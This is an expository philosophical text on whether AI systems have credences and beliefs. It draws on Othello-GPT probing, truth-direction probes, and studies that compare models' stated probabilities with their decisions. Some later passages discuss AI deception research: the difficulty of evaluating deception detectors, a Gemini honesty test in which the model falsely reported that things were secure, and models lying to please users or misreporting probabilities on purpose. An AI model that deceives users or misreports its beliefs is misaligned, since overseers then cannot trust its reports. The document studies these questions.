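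This method can identify Robo's credences even if Robo is currently as indifferent as the monk, but only if no two sets of credences would produce the same full range. Elliott has no general proof of this, because a proof would depend on the details of the decision theory, but he gives a reason to expect it. Suppose we could give Zee and Zed, who have no preferences, desires on which outcome *a* has a utility of 1, *b* has 0, and *c* has 0.6. We then offer each of them a choice between *c* for certain and a gamble that yields *a* if the mountain is Everest and *b* if it isn't. The gamble would be worth 0.6 to Zee, who would be indifferent, and 0.7 to Zed, who would prefer it. Their different credences would therefore produce different preferences.

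If this is right, the monk would have credences even if credences were defined entirely by their connections with preferences. The example would then refute only accounts that depend on actual preferences. But Christensen had already objected that a being without preferences might be unable to form any, or that the change that gave it some might destroy its representations of the world. Suppose the only operation that could make the monk want things would also erase his memory of mountains. He would then not combine his present credence about Everest with his new desires.

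Elliott's full account avoids this by looking beyond the individual, as Lewis's does. A human being has certain credences by being in a state that best fits the overall role of those credences in a typical, well-functioning human. The monk's credences depend on how his state would combine with desires in such a person, even if the operation would destroy that state in him.

### Other things that credences do

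Christensen thinks it is a mistake to define credence by its connection with preference, because credence is also connected with emotions, performance, health and other beliefs. A man becomes more frightened as he grows more confident that a stranger is in his house. Someone with little hope of getting a job becomes sad, and an athlete who expects to fail may perform badly. Patients who are confident that they are taking an effective medicine often improve because of that confidence, even if the pill is a placebo. A meteorologist grows more confident of rain after revising her beliefs about where the weather systems are. Christensen argues that if a credence were only a disposition to form certain preferences, its connection with fear would be a mystery.

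Elliott agrees that a full account should include these other roles, but he gives the connection with preference more weight. He imagines that a credence has three roles, weighted 3, 2 and 1, and that a state counts as the credence if the roles it fills add up to at least 4 and no other state does better. The two lighter roles add up to only 3, so a state must fill the heaviest role and at least one other. He thinks the connection with preference is like the heaviest role. In support, he describes a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there were one. We say the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to go by the behaviour and not the evidence. But this shows only which we favour when the two conflict. In the monk's case no choice conflicts with the evidence, so the example gives no reason to deny him beliefs that fit his evidence.

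Elliott's more substantial reason is that he thinks nothing else explains as well why a credence can be 2/3 and not merely fairly high. Some rival explanations begin with comparisons of confidence. For example, Sally might be exactly as confident of rain as she is that a ball drawn from a bag of three will be one of two particular balls. If she thinks the three balls equally likely, her credence in rain is 2/3, and we needn't mention a prize. The monk could make the same comparison about Everest. Elliott argues against these rivals elsewhere, and they too need many comparisons to yield exact numbers. Still, they offer a way to measure credences where the betting formula gives only 0/0.

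The monk's credences would probably also lack some of the other roles Christensen describes. The man in the house is afraid partly because he doesn't want a stranger to attack him, and the applicant is sad because she wanted the job. Without preferences, a credence may produce little fear or sadness. The roles most likely to remain are those in responding to evidence and drawing conclusions.

### A system that has never wanted anything

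The monk is human, and he presumably had preferences once. Suppose instead that engineers build a single weather forecasting system and give it no goals. It uses readings from its sensors to calculate that the probability of rain is 2/3. It has never had preferences, and it doesn't belong to a kind whose members have them.

Lewis's appeal to a population doesn't obviously help here. He said that if Karl were a unique being, it would be right to interpret him as an individual. He did include in the population some of the ways an individual might have been, so a possible reply is that the engineers could have given the forecaster goals. But it is unclear whether a forecaster with goals would be the same kind of thing. Lewis allowed that an individual's beliefs are indeterminate to the extent that it is unclear which kind matters and different choices lead to conflicting interpretations.

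Elliott's method would work if the forecaster had something like Robo's "des" compartment, set so that every outcome had the same value, because there could then be a fact about how its states would combine with desires even if it had never had any. If it has no such compartment, an engineer would have to add one, and the forecaster's preferences would depend on how she connected it. Success semantics had the same problem with pure recorders. The sensible choice would be to treat the stored 2/3 as a credence in rain, because the number rises when clouds gather and falls when they clear. But then the forecaster's response to evidence has already determined what the number is about.

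Charity therefore seems the most promising of these proposals, since the forecaster does have evidence. But Lewis meant Charity to work together with Rationalisation, and the forecaster has no preferences to rationalise, so an interpreter would have to rely almost entirely on its evidence. An interpreter who attributed whatever beliefs the evidence supported would never discover that the forecaster had reasoned badly. Lewis later wanted an interpretation to cover an individual's states at many times, which suggests a remedy. If reading the stored number as a credence in rain made sense of a thousand forecasts, an interpreter could reasonably say that the forecaster had got the next one wrong.

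But a similar interpretation might fit a thousand tree rings, if we read each narrow ring as registering a dry year. A defender would have to explain why the forecaster has credences and the tree doesn't by pointing to what the forecaster does with its states, such as revising an estimate when a new reading conflicts with it. Elliott would say this isn't enough, because a state with no suitable connection to preference is not a credence. Christensen finds it perfectly coherent that a being with no preferences could use evidence to represent the world in degrees. Taking credence as primitive, as Eriksson and Hájek recommend, would allow for such a being but would not settle whether the forecaster is one.

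## Othello-GPT: a network trained only to predict

Researchers have built real networks that, like the imaginary goalless forecaster, only predict. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then looked inside it for a record of the board's state.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so someone who had only a list of the squares played would have to replay the game to work out which discs are now black.

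Othello-GPT's only input was a series of labels such as A4 and H6, one for each move. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next label, not to win. They did not tell it the rules, that C4 is next to B4, or even that there is a board. They trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

The version trained on random games learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

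### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for the board using probes, which are small classifiers trained to identify some feature from a network's activations. Each probe received the activations after a series of moves, but not the moves themselves, and classified a given square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, whereas a nonlinear probe is a small network that can combine them in more complicated ways. The network processes its input in eight stages, called layers, and the table gives each probe's error rate at the layer where it did best.

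| Othello-GPT's training | Illegal top predictions | Squares a linear probe misread | Squares a nonlinear probe misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Probes do better than that on the activations of an untrained network, because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves. But a nonlinear probe misclassified a quarter of the squares in the untrained network, so it couldn't have computed the board state on its own. Most of the information it found in the trained network must have come from what that network had learned to compute.

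Li and colleagues concluded in *Emergent World Representations* that the network had no simple linear code for the board. This seems to have been wrong, since *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same trained network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the different models had learned very similar features.

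The inner board is imperfect, however. An error rate of 1.7 per cent means about one wrong square in every position, and the championship version's rate means about six. Li and colleagues also found that their probes did best on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for too long. They inferred that the network is slow to update a square after it changes and later loses some of that information. The network may still predict legal moves because a typical move depends on only a few squares, so errors elsewhere do no harm. Some of the errors may also come from the probes rather than the network.

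A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, an engineer might be able to work out a factory's output from the heat of its walls, even though nobody running the factory uses that information. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activations to see whether its predictions changed.

1. They gave the network part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its activations.
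2. They chose a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read its white disc as black.
3. They let the network continue, repeating the adjustment at each later layer.
4. They compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The third step was necessary because later layers also use unaltered information about earlier moves. In one example, the network restored a disc to its original colour in the layer after the first adjustment, and stopped doing so only after further adjustments.

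For each altered board, the researchers counted the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal moves that it predicted. In 1,000 positions that could arise in a legal game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 when judged against the altered boards. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network's predictions therefore depend on the states from which the probe decodes a board.

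### What makes the activations about a board

These activations might be about a board because they carry information about it, because they match its structure, because the network uses them, or because training selected them for the information they carry. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models meet conditions of all these kinds, and adds that representations should also follow ordinary patterns of reasoning. Carrying information is not enough, because a tree ring carries information but is never wrong.

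Matching a structure is a more demanding condition. On structural accounts of content, a representation works somewhat like a map, because the relations among its parts match the relations among the things it represents. The standard example is a rat's place cells, which are brain cells that are each most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, and the rat may use this pattern to plan a short route before it sets off.

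Iwan Williams (not the Williams of the airport machine argument) points out that such matches are too easy to find. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), he argues that a match grounds content only if the system exploits it. He divides this requirement into two conditions.

The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations that make up the inner structure. In an example he takes from Nicholas Shea, slight differences in colour between someone's nerve cells might happen to match something in her surroundings, but they don't represent anything because nothing in her brain responds to those colours. The match must also help explain why the system succeeds at what it does. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would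 not help the frog catch flies, even if its brain were sensitive to the distances between the patterns.

The second condition is difficult for a network that has only received text. In several language models, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" are about as similar to one another as the colours are. The models may represent colours, or they might only be tracking words, since words for similar colours may appear in similar sentences. In that case, the match with the colours would be a side effect. Iwan Williams suggests testing this with cases where the facts differ from the patterns in the text. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of words, and see which adjustment improves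 the model's performance more.

He doesn't discuss Othello-GPT, but the experiments on it come close to this test. The board and the statistics of the game lists ordinarily agree, since the board determines which moves are legal. In positions that no legal game could produce, the network had no statistics to follow, but it still predicted the moves that the altered board would allow. This is good evidence that it uses the structure of the board and doesn't only store which moves tend to follow which.

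It is less clear which board the activations are about. Nobody played the 20 million random games, so there were no discs for the network to be right or wrong about. At most, its activations represent the abstract position that follows from a list of moves under the rules. Such a state can still be false in the sense that it doesn't match the position, as a calculator's 13 doesn't match the sum. But the network's success with Othello doesn't show that a text-only network could have states about colours, capitals or anything else outside its text.

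### Training as selection

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential reason to doubt that a network trained only to predict could have beliefs. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable used by two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may look sensible, but like Searle's room, it deals only with symbols and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

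Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that a system can be connected with things it has never encountered. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they ask how a network's internal states could be about the world and not just about patterns in language. In a later summary, they give two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text were dealing with the world. Most of us learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly too, though a text-only model depends on others for all its information.

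The second condition comes from teleosemantics. Training changes one network's connections a little at a time to reduce its errors, rather than selecting among competing networks as natural selection does among animals. But teleosemanticists already accept that learning can give a state a function, as in Dretske's example of the rat and the light. Shea also treats learning from feedback as one of several processes that can determine what counts as success.

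What the network was selected for depends on the feedback it received. Iwan Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, and a model completes the sentence "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". On his account, the model has succeeded if its training rewarded it only for predicting the most likely words, because most people still write "Warsaw", but it has failed if developers then trained it further by having people reward true answers.

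Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on this further training. Rewarding accurate answers favours internal states that carry information about whatever makes those answers accurate. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow fields. Their example is a model that learns to track a game board because this helps it predict legal moves.

They also deny that a system needs a body for its states to be about the world, or that having one is enough. If engineers attach a language model to a robot and use it only to turn requests into commands, the model's states don't become about the robot's surroundings just because another part of the machine moves through them. If engineers instead train the whole system on images, movements and results, its states can become about those surroundings, because training favours states that help it act successfully. On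 this view, whether states are about the world depends on how they came to guide success, and success need not involve movement.

Some critics accept the teleosemantic conditions but draw a different conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that after initial training alone, a model's activations represent which words occur together, and that further training shifts them towards representing what people believe, as expressed in their writing and ratings. A rater who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the model for agreeing with her, so training seems to favour states that match her beliefs rather than the facts.

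This objection is serious, but it may also rule out beliefs that people clearly have. A child who learns geography at school gets approval for saying what her teacher believes, yet her beliefs are about cities. She can visit those cities, but she can also have beliefs about ancient Babylon, which she will never visit. A better answer may be that feedback doesn't have to come from raters. If developers reward a model when a program it has written runs correctly, a rater's beliefs about the program make no difference. The objection is therefore stronger against some kinds of training than others.

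*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that since these models learn only to predict pieces of text in their initial training, any beliefs they have must be about correlations between pieces of text. Herrmann and Levinstein hold in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that arguments like this confuse a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people keep track of many other things because doing so helped them leave descendants. Similarly, keeping track of the facts may help a model predict text.

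A study of off-the-shelf language models gives some support to this reply. If a lamp flashes red or green according to a hidden setting that changes from time to time, someone who sees only the flashes can calculate how likely each setting is. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, but the term does not imply belief in the ordinary sense. Two series of flashes may make red equally likely next but favour different settings, and so lead to different predictions about later flashes. A belief state can therefore contain more than a prediction of the next flash.

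*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used 40 processes of this general kind. For each sequence, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations at 1,000 positions and tested it on another 4,000. The probes recovered more about the hidden states than the next-step probabilities alone provide, and the surplus was larger for the processes where theory predicted it would be. For one process, Mess3, the two kinds of information are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could have distinguished them.

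So a network that learned only to predict the next item can have states that carry information about what produces the items. But the critics could reply that the belief state is only a compact summary of the statistics of the whole future sequence. The two descriptions are hard to distinguish for the lamp. They are easier to distinguish when the process has features that also affect things besides the sequence, as a country's capital affects where its parliament meets as well as what people write.

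Another objection concerns how representation begins. A new network has random connections, and none of its states yet means anything to any other part. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts that teleosemantics may explain what a state represents once a system uses representations. But it argues that the theory can't also explain how the first representations arose, because the idea of a selected mechanism with the right kind of use already assumes such a system. If so, teleosemantics may explain what the trained network's activations represent, but not when they began to represent anything during training. The same gap exists in its explanation of representation in frogs.

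### From representing a board to believing something

Even if Othello-GPT represents positions, it may not believe anything about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models know or understand anything. A model could represent the sentence "Paris is in France" without taking it to be true, and so without believing it. Some researchers have therefore looked for a difference between how models process true and false sentences.

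One can picture a network's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for true sentences tend to lie further along some direction than the points for false ones, the model may be marking sentences as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences with high accuracy, but their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and none like "Paris is not the capital of France". *Still no lie detector for language models* tested their method and one by Collin Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but between 40 and 60 per cent accurate on negated versions, even after training on some negated sentences.

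These probes had not found truth. A model that really took Paris to be the capital of France would not lose track of that fact because someone inserted "not" into a sentence. This sort of confusion is hard to avoid when the data consist of well-known facts, because the true sentences usually share many other features, such as being easy to check online and widely believed. A probe could pick up any of these features. On the view that training directs models towards what people believe, it would most likely pick up whether a sentence is widely believed.

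Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know. This is partly because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success.
2. Coherence: the representation should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negations of both as false. It should also cover combinations of sentences.
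3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model should tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it outputs.

None of these criteria is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy. Burns and colleagues looked mainly for coherence, but judgments about what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as judgments about what is true. Uniformity is mainly a practical requirement, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, since a model might represent truth in several ways that we find hard to read. We would still say that a person has beliefs if her brain stored facts about cities differently from facts about numbers.

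The accuracy requirement leaves room for false beliefs, because Herrmann and Levinstein intend it only as a starting point, much as Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker is mostly right. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable, given its evidence, instead of whether they are true, but they think reasonableness is generally much harder to test. An experimenter who controlled everything a model read could give it thoroughly false beliefs, just as Descartes's demon might deceive a person. Such a model would be a useful case, because what it ought to believe would differ from what is true.

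Use is the hardest requirement to test. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict. Suppose a researcher alters a model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and someone then asks the model what to take on a walk in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the belief. But a model trying to deceive the person would use the same belief to give the opposite advice.

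In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple true and false statements to study how models represent truth. They altered the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true or false and tested whether this changed the model's answer when asked if the statement was true. They also found that the direction for truth could differ between closely related groups of statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities. This difference counts against uniformity and, to some extent, against coherence.

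In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four requirements and got better results. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and shifting their activations along the directions that the probes had identified reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to these models on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism.

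We would expect only moderate coherence from people too, so it is not a decisive objection. The kind of incoherence matters more. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth directions are sensitive to preceding sentences. A believer should also be sensitive to context if it contains evidence, but she can read a novel in which Paris is the capital of Germany without believing that it is. A model's states would be more like her beliefs if they responded differently to a sentence that gives a reason to think something and one that merely mentions it.

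### Whether predicting is a use

Action-based theories generally connect belief with what the believer wants. Herrmann and Levinstein, who doubt that language models have preferences, require only that true representations help explain skilful performance. Othello-GPT meets at least this part of their requirement of use, since altering its inner board changes its predictions to fit the altered board.

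But its predictions are more like the detective's list than the shopper's. During training, the next move came from a recorded game, regardless of what the network predicted. If it predicted A4 and the recorded move was H6, the training procedure changed the network, not the game record. The network's output therefore has the direction of fit of a belief. Its inner board helps it predict the next move, but not bring anything about.

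Papineau's theory allows for consumers that only process what they receive. Othello-GPT's later layers use the network's representation of the board to compute which moves are legal, and they can do this well or badly. As noted earlier, a pure recorder's final state would have no content if nothing used it. Training partly removes this difficulty by comparing each prediction with the actual move and adjusting the network after a mismatch. Othello-GPT is therefore an actual system with a history of selection for predicting well. But the training procedure is outside the network and stops before the network is put to use. After that, the network is no longer corrected, though its states may keep the functions they acquired, as a frog's do when its tongue can no longer move.

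Success semantics is harder to apply to Othello-GPT. Tom's belief about the fridge serves several desires, which help to show what he believes. Othello-GPT uses its inner board for only one purpose. The same board could guide it to different moves if it wanted to win or to lose, but it has no such desires and nothing that could combine them with the board. It resembles the frog, whose signal guides only its tongue. General language models are more flexible, because one stored fact can affect their answers to many questions, although whoever is asking usually supplies the purpose.

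The network outputs a probability for each of the 60 possible moves but doesn't choose one. If a separate program picked moves using these probabilities and fed them back in, the network's predictions would affect the game it was predicting. But the version trained on random games would not have learned to favour one legal move over another, because its training never rewarded it for how a game went. It might produce an entire game of legal moves without trying to win for either side.

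## Chatbots: whether their words are actions

A chatbot produces text piece by piece, much as Othello-GPT could produce a game move by move. But a user who reads "Take the earlier train" may take it, whereas nobody relies on a list of random Othello moves. A person who gave this advice would be acting on her beliefs about the trains. It is harder to say whether the chatbot acts on a belief, or acts at all.

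In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein point out that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue, partly from evidence about Othello-GPT, that language models have such representations. They leave open whether the models also have stable dispositions to act as beliefs and desires would lead them to.

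These tendencies matter most to interpretationists, who would say that a model with excellent representations but disorganised behaviour believes nothing. Representational accounts such as Dretske's also require a believer's representations to guide its behaviour, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this requirement will be easier to check, because researchers can see everything that happens inside a network.

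### Moves in a game

One obstacle is that a chatbot can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that engineers have already connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of crisps among other objects on a counter and pick it up when asked. They also think text is enough, since much human action now consists of typing, and they see no reason to deny beliefs to a person who acted only through text. The man with motor neurone disease who spelled out requests for soup was nearly such a person. His requests were actions because he wanted soup and used the words to get it.

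A chatbot's words could therefore be actions if it used them to pursue a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues as evidence that it might. The study had versions of ChatGPT play games that economists use to study cooperation. In one, the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer.

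Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that the models can use game theory to deal with other players. The earlier round was part of the text the model was continuing, so a passage about receiving offers may have made a generous offer a more likely continuation, whether or not the model had any aim in the game. To rule this out, we would need to know whether a model's strategy stays the same when the instructions change in ways that shouldn't matter to someone trying to win.

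Such changes often alter a model's behaviour. A small difference in the wording of a question can lead to a very different answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as means to a single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to beat the user at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Another is that a chatbot has one stable aim, such as pleasing its users, and gives inconsistent answers because it lies to achieve that aim.

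The second reply needs more support, because almost any answer could please somebody. If we assume a wish to please only after seeing what the chatbot wrote, we have chosen the desire to fit the behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. The first reply has better support, since a chess opponent in the middle of a game does behave predictably, but it implies that the beliefs last only as long as the conversation.

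### Words without deeds

Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the ice on a lake is safe, then walks home the long way round the shore. His route is good evidence that he doesn't believe what he told them. Now suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "The ice is safe" for one user and "The ice is not safe" for another. The chatbot takes no comparable action that could show which sentence, if either, expresses a belief.

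Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that this makes deception detectors hard to test. Such a detector would reveal when a system was trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some result. To test one, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and the label depends on what the system believes. With people, the most convincing evidence of belief is an action that contradicts what they say. A model that only converses has no clear distinction between acting and speaking. Williams thought that a believer must be able to say something other than what he believes, but when such a model contradicts itself, nothing shows which statement it believes.

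Uncertainty about goals makes the problem worse. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so if we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We know that a dog wants food, so if it digs under a bush, it probably believes there is a bone there. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses about what animals in general want, but nobody has a comparable list for language models. Smith and colleagues compare the suggestion that a model wants to reduce its errors in training to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

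A model may also treat a conversation as fiction. In one honesty test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him. The test counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since it seems to have been writing a scene.

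They then told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, whereas after the scenes from the honesty test it almost always identified itself as Gemini once they told it that it could stop role-playing. They think the Qwen instructions may have changed what the model believed about itself. They answer the objection that Gemini was only obeying its instructions by saying that asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

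Questioning is a sensible way to distinguish a belief from a pretence without looking for a bodily action. A child pretending to be a dragon will usually drop the pretence when her mother asks what she wants for lunch. But questioning would not expose a model that kept up its lie in every answer, which is the kind of model a deception detector is meant to catch.

A chatbot's lack of a body is only part of the difficulty. Researchers who study chatbots also have little idea what a chatbot wants, and its conversations often have no consequences for it, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement it stands by. If the man who asked for soup had written in one message that he was hungry and in another that he wasn't, his family could have seen which message he stood by when the soup arrived, because they knew a good deal about what he wanted and his words had consequences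 that mattered to him.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Even in a text-only experiment, researchers can ask a model for a probability and, separately, for a decision that ought to depend on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did this with four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young patients. They gave a model the facts about a patient and asked how likely a certain condition was. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Using separate conversations kept the model from simply making its second answer agree with its first. They used 200 cases for each problem and repeated each case five times.

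Yamin and colleagues asked whether the models' decisions could have come from someone who believed the stated probabilities and had some consistent set of preferences, allowing for a degree of randomness. This gave them two requirements to test without assuming that the models preferred any outcome to another.

1. Once we know the stated probability, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first. If decisions like this turn out to be right more often than chance, they reflect information that the stated probability left out.
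2. As the stated probability rises, the decisions should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

The second requirement is necessary because a model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would satisfy the first.

All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed the first test, so the models' decisions carried information that their stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. These averages are uncertain, and for two of the four models the true figure could be zero. On the second test, nine combinations clearly shifted in the right direction, the results for six were consistent with such a shift, and only one clearly went wrong.

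Yamin and colleagues note that a model that met both requirements would be indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a reasonable decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities, but it might still be misreporting them on purpose. A model can also do well on these tests and badly on others. For instance, a patient's chance of being ill should equal the average of the chances given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models often broke this rule, including some whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well.

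Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat neither the statement nor the decision as the belief. They ask whether a single hidden number for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict both. They used 500 cases from each of three fields:

- patients whom a doctor might test for kidney disease;
- players in Werewolf, a game in which one player secretly plays the werewolf and the others try to identify and eliminate it;
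- social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

For each case they asked a model 16 separate questions. It had to answer one with a probability, two with a judgement on a five-point scale, and 13 with a decision, such as whether to vote against a certain player in the last round.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets, which presented the same choice in different ways. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if a player is the werewolf and loses one point if not. If *p* is the probability that she is, the average gain from betting is

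*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). When *r* is 2, someone who cares only about the average number of points should bet if *p* is above one third. The same threshold applies if overlooking a werewolf is twice as costly as accusing an innocent player. A third version of the question simply stated the threshold.

For the most capable models, one hidden number predicted the answers well. Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they put cases in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best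 models, the answer to the direct question about probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

The strongest model whose decisions Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, also acted near the thresholds in its instructions, however they presented the choice. Weaker models often required a higher probability before taking a bet than before making an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, so it is not necessarily incoherent. Pal and colleagues (2025), among others, had argued that models' actions are inconsistent with their stated beliefs. A model that calls an event 60 per cent likely and refuses a bet at two to one does seem inconsistent, since the bet would gain it 0.8 points on average. The newer results suggest that such inconsistency is common in weak models and much rarer in strong ones.

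The experiment resembles Elliott's method for finding out what the indifferent monks believe, which keeps someone's credences fixed and varies his desires. Smolin and Wilder kept the case the same and varied the payoffs in the instructions, and the best models' decisions changed as one would expect if their degree of belief had stayed fixed. Unlike the imaginary weather forecaster, which had no way to combine its stored probability with a goal, these models can combine their information with goals that someone else supplies, without an engineer wiring in each one.

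Even so, every decision in both studies was itself text. Nobody tested a patient or lost a bet, and in the Werewolf cases the model read a transcript of other models' games and wrote how it would vote. The experiments therefore compared words with words. A questionnaire that asks people how they would bet does the same, but it can still reveal something about their beliefs if their answers fit together in ways they could not easily have arranged. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

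### One model, many conversations

If a chatbot has beliefs, they might belong to the trained network, which is the same for every user, or to the network together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder looked for evidence by testing two models on 30 cases from each field. They had each model reason about a case five separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically about half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict those given after another, but usually not as well as answers that followed the same reasoning.

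So the conversations seem to share a good deal but also diverge, like two students who had the same lessons and then thought about a problem separately. This somewhat supports the idea that each conversation has its own believer. It also suggests that not every contradiction between two conversations is a lie. The two replies about the ice may come from different reasoning based on the same information.

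It also bears on an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that someone believes something only if they can change their mind in response to strong evidence against it. Training ends before people use a chatbot, so it might seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from the text of a conversation. A model that has just been given two examples of a task will often do it better the third time. They admit that the model keeps none of this for the next conversation, but people forget things too. On their reading, Helton's condition might allow the temporary states of a conversation to be beliefs but exclude the lasting information in the connections. That would be odd, because in people we usually think of the lasting states as the beliefs.

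### Answering, knowing and believing

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots do not base what they do in conversation on their knowledge. He grants that they have knowledge, but only in the practical sense in which a textbook contains it. He doubts that they believe anything, because he regards believing as a mental act of committing oneself to a claim despite uncertainty. He thinks this disconnect between knowledge and behaviour explains why chatbots make things up, and that more training of the same kind can't remove it, because learning to predict text does not connect the two.

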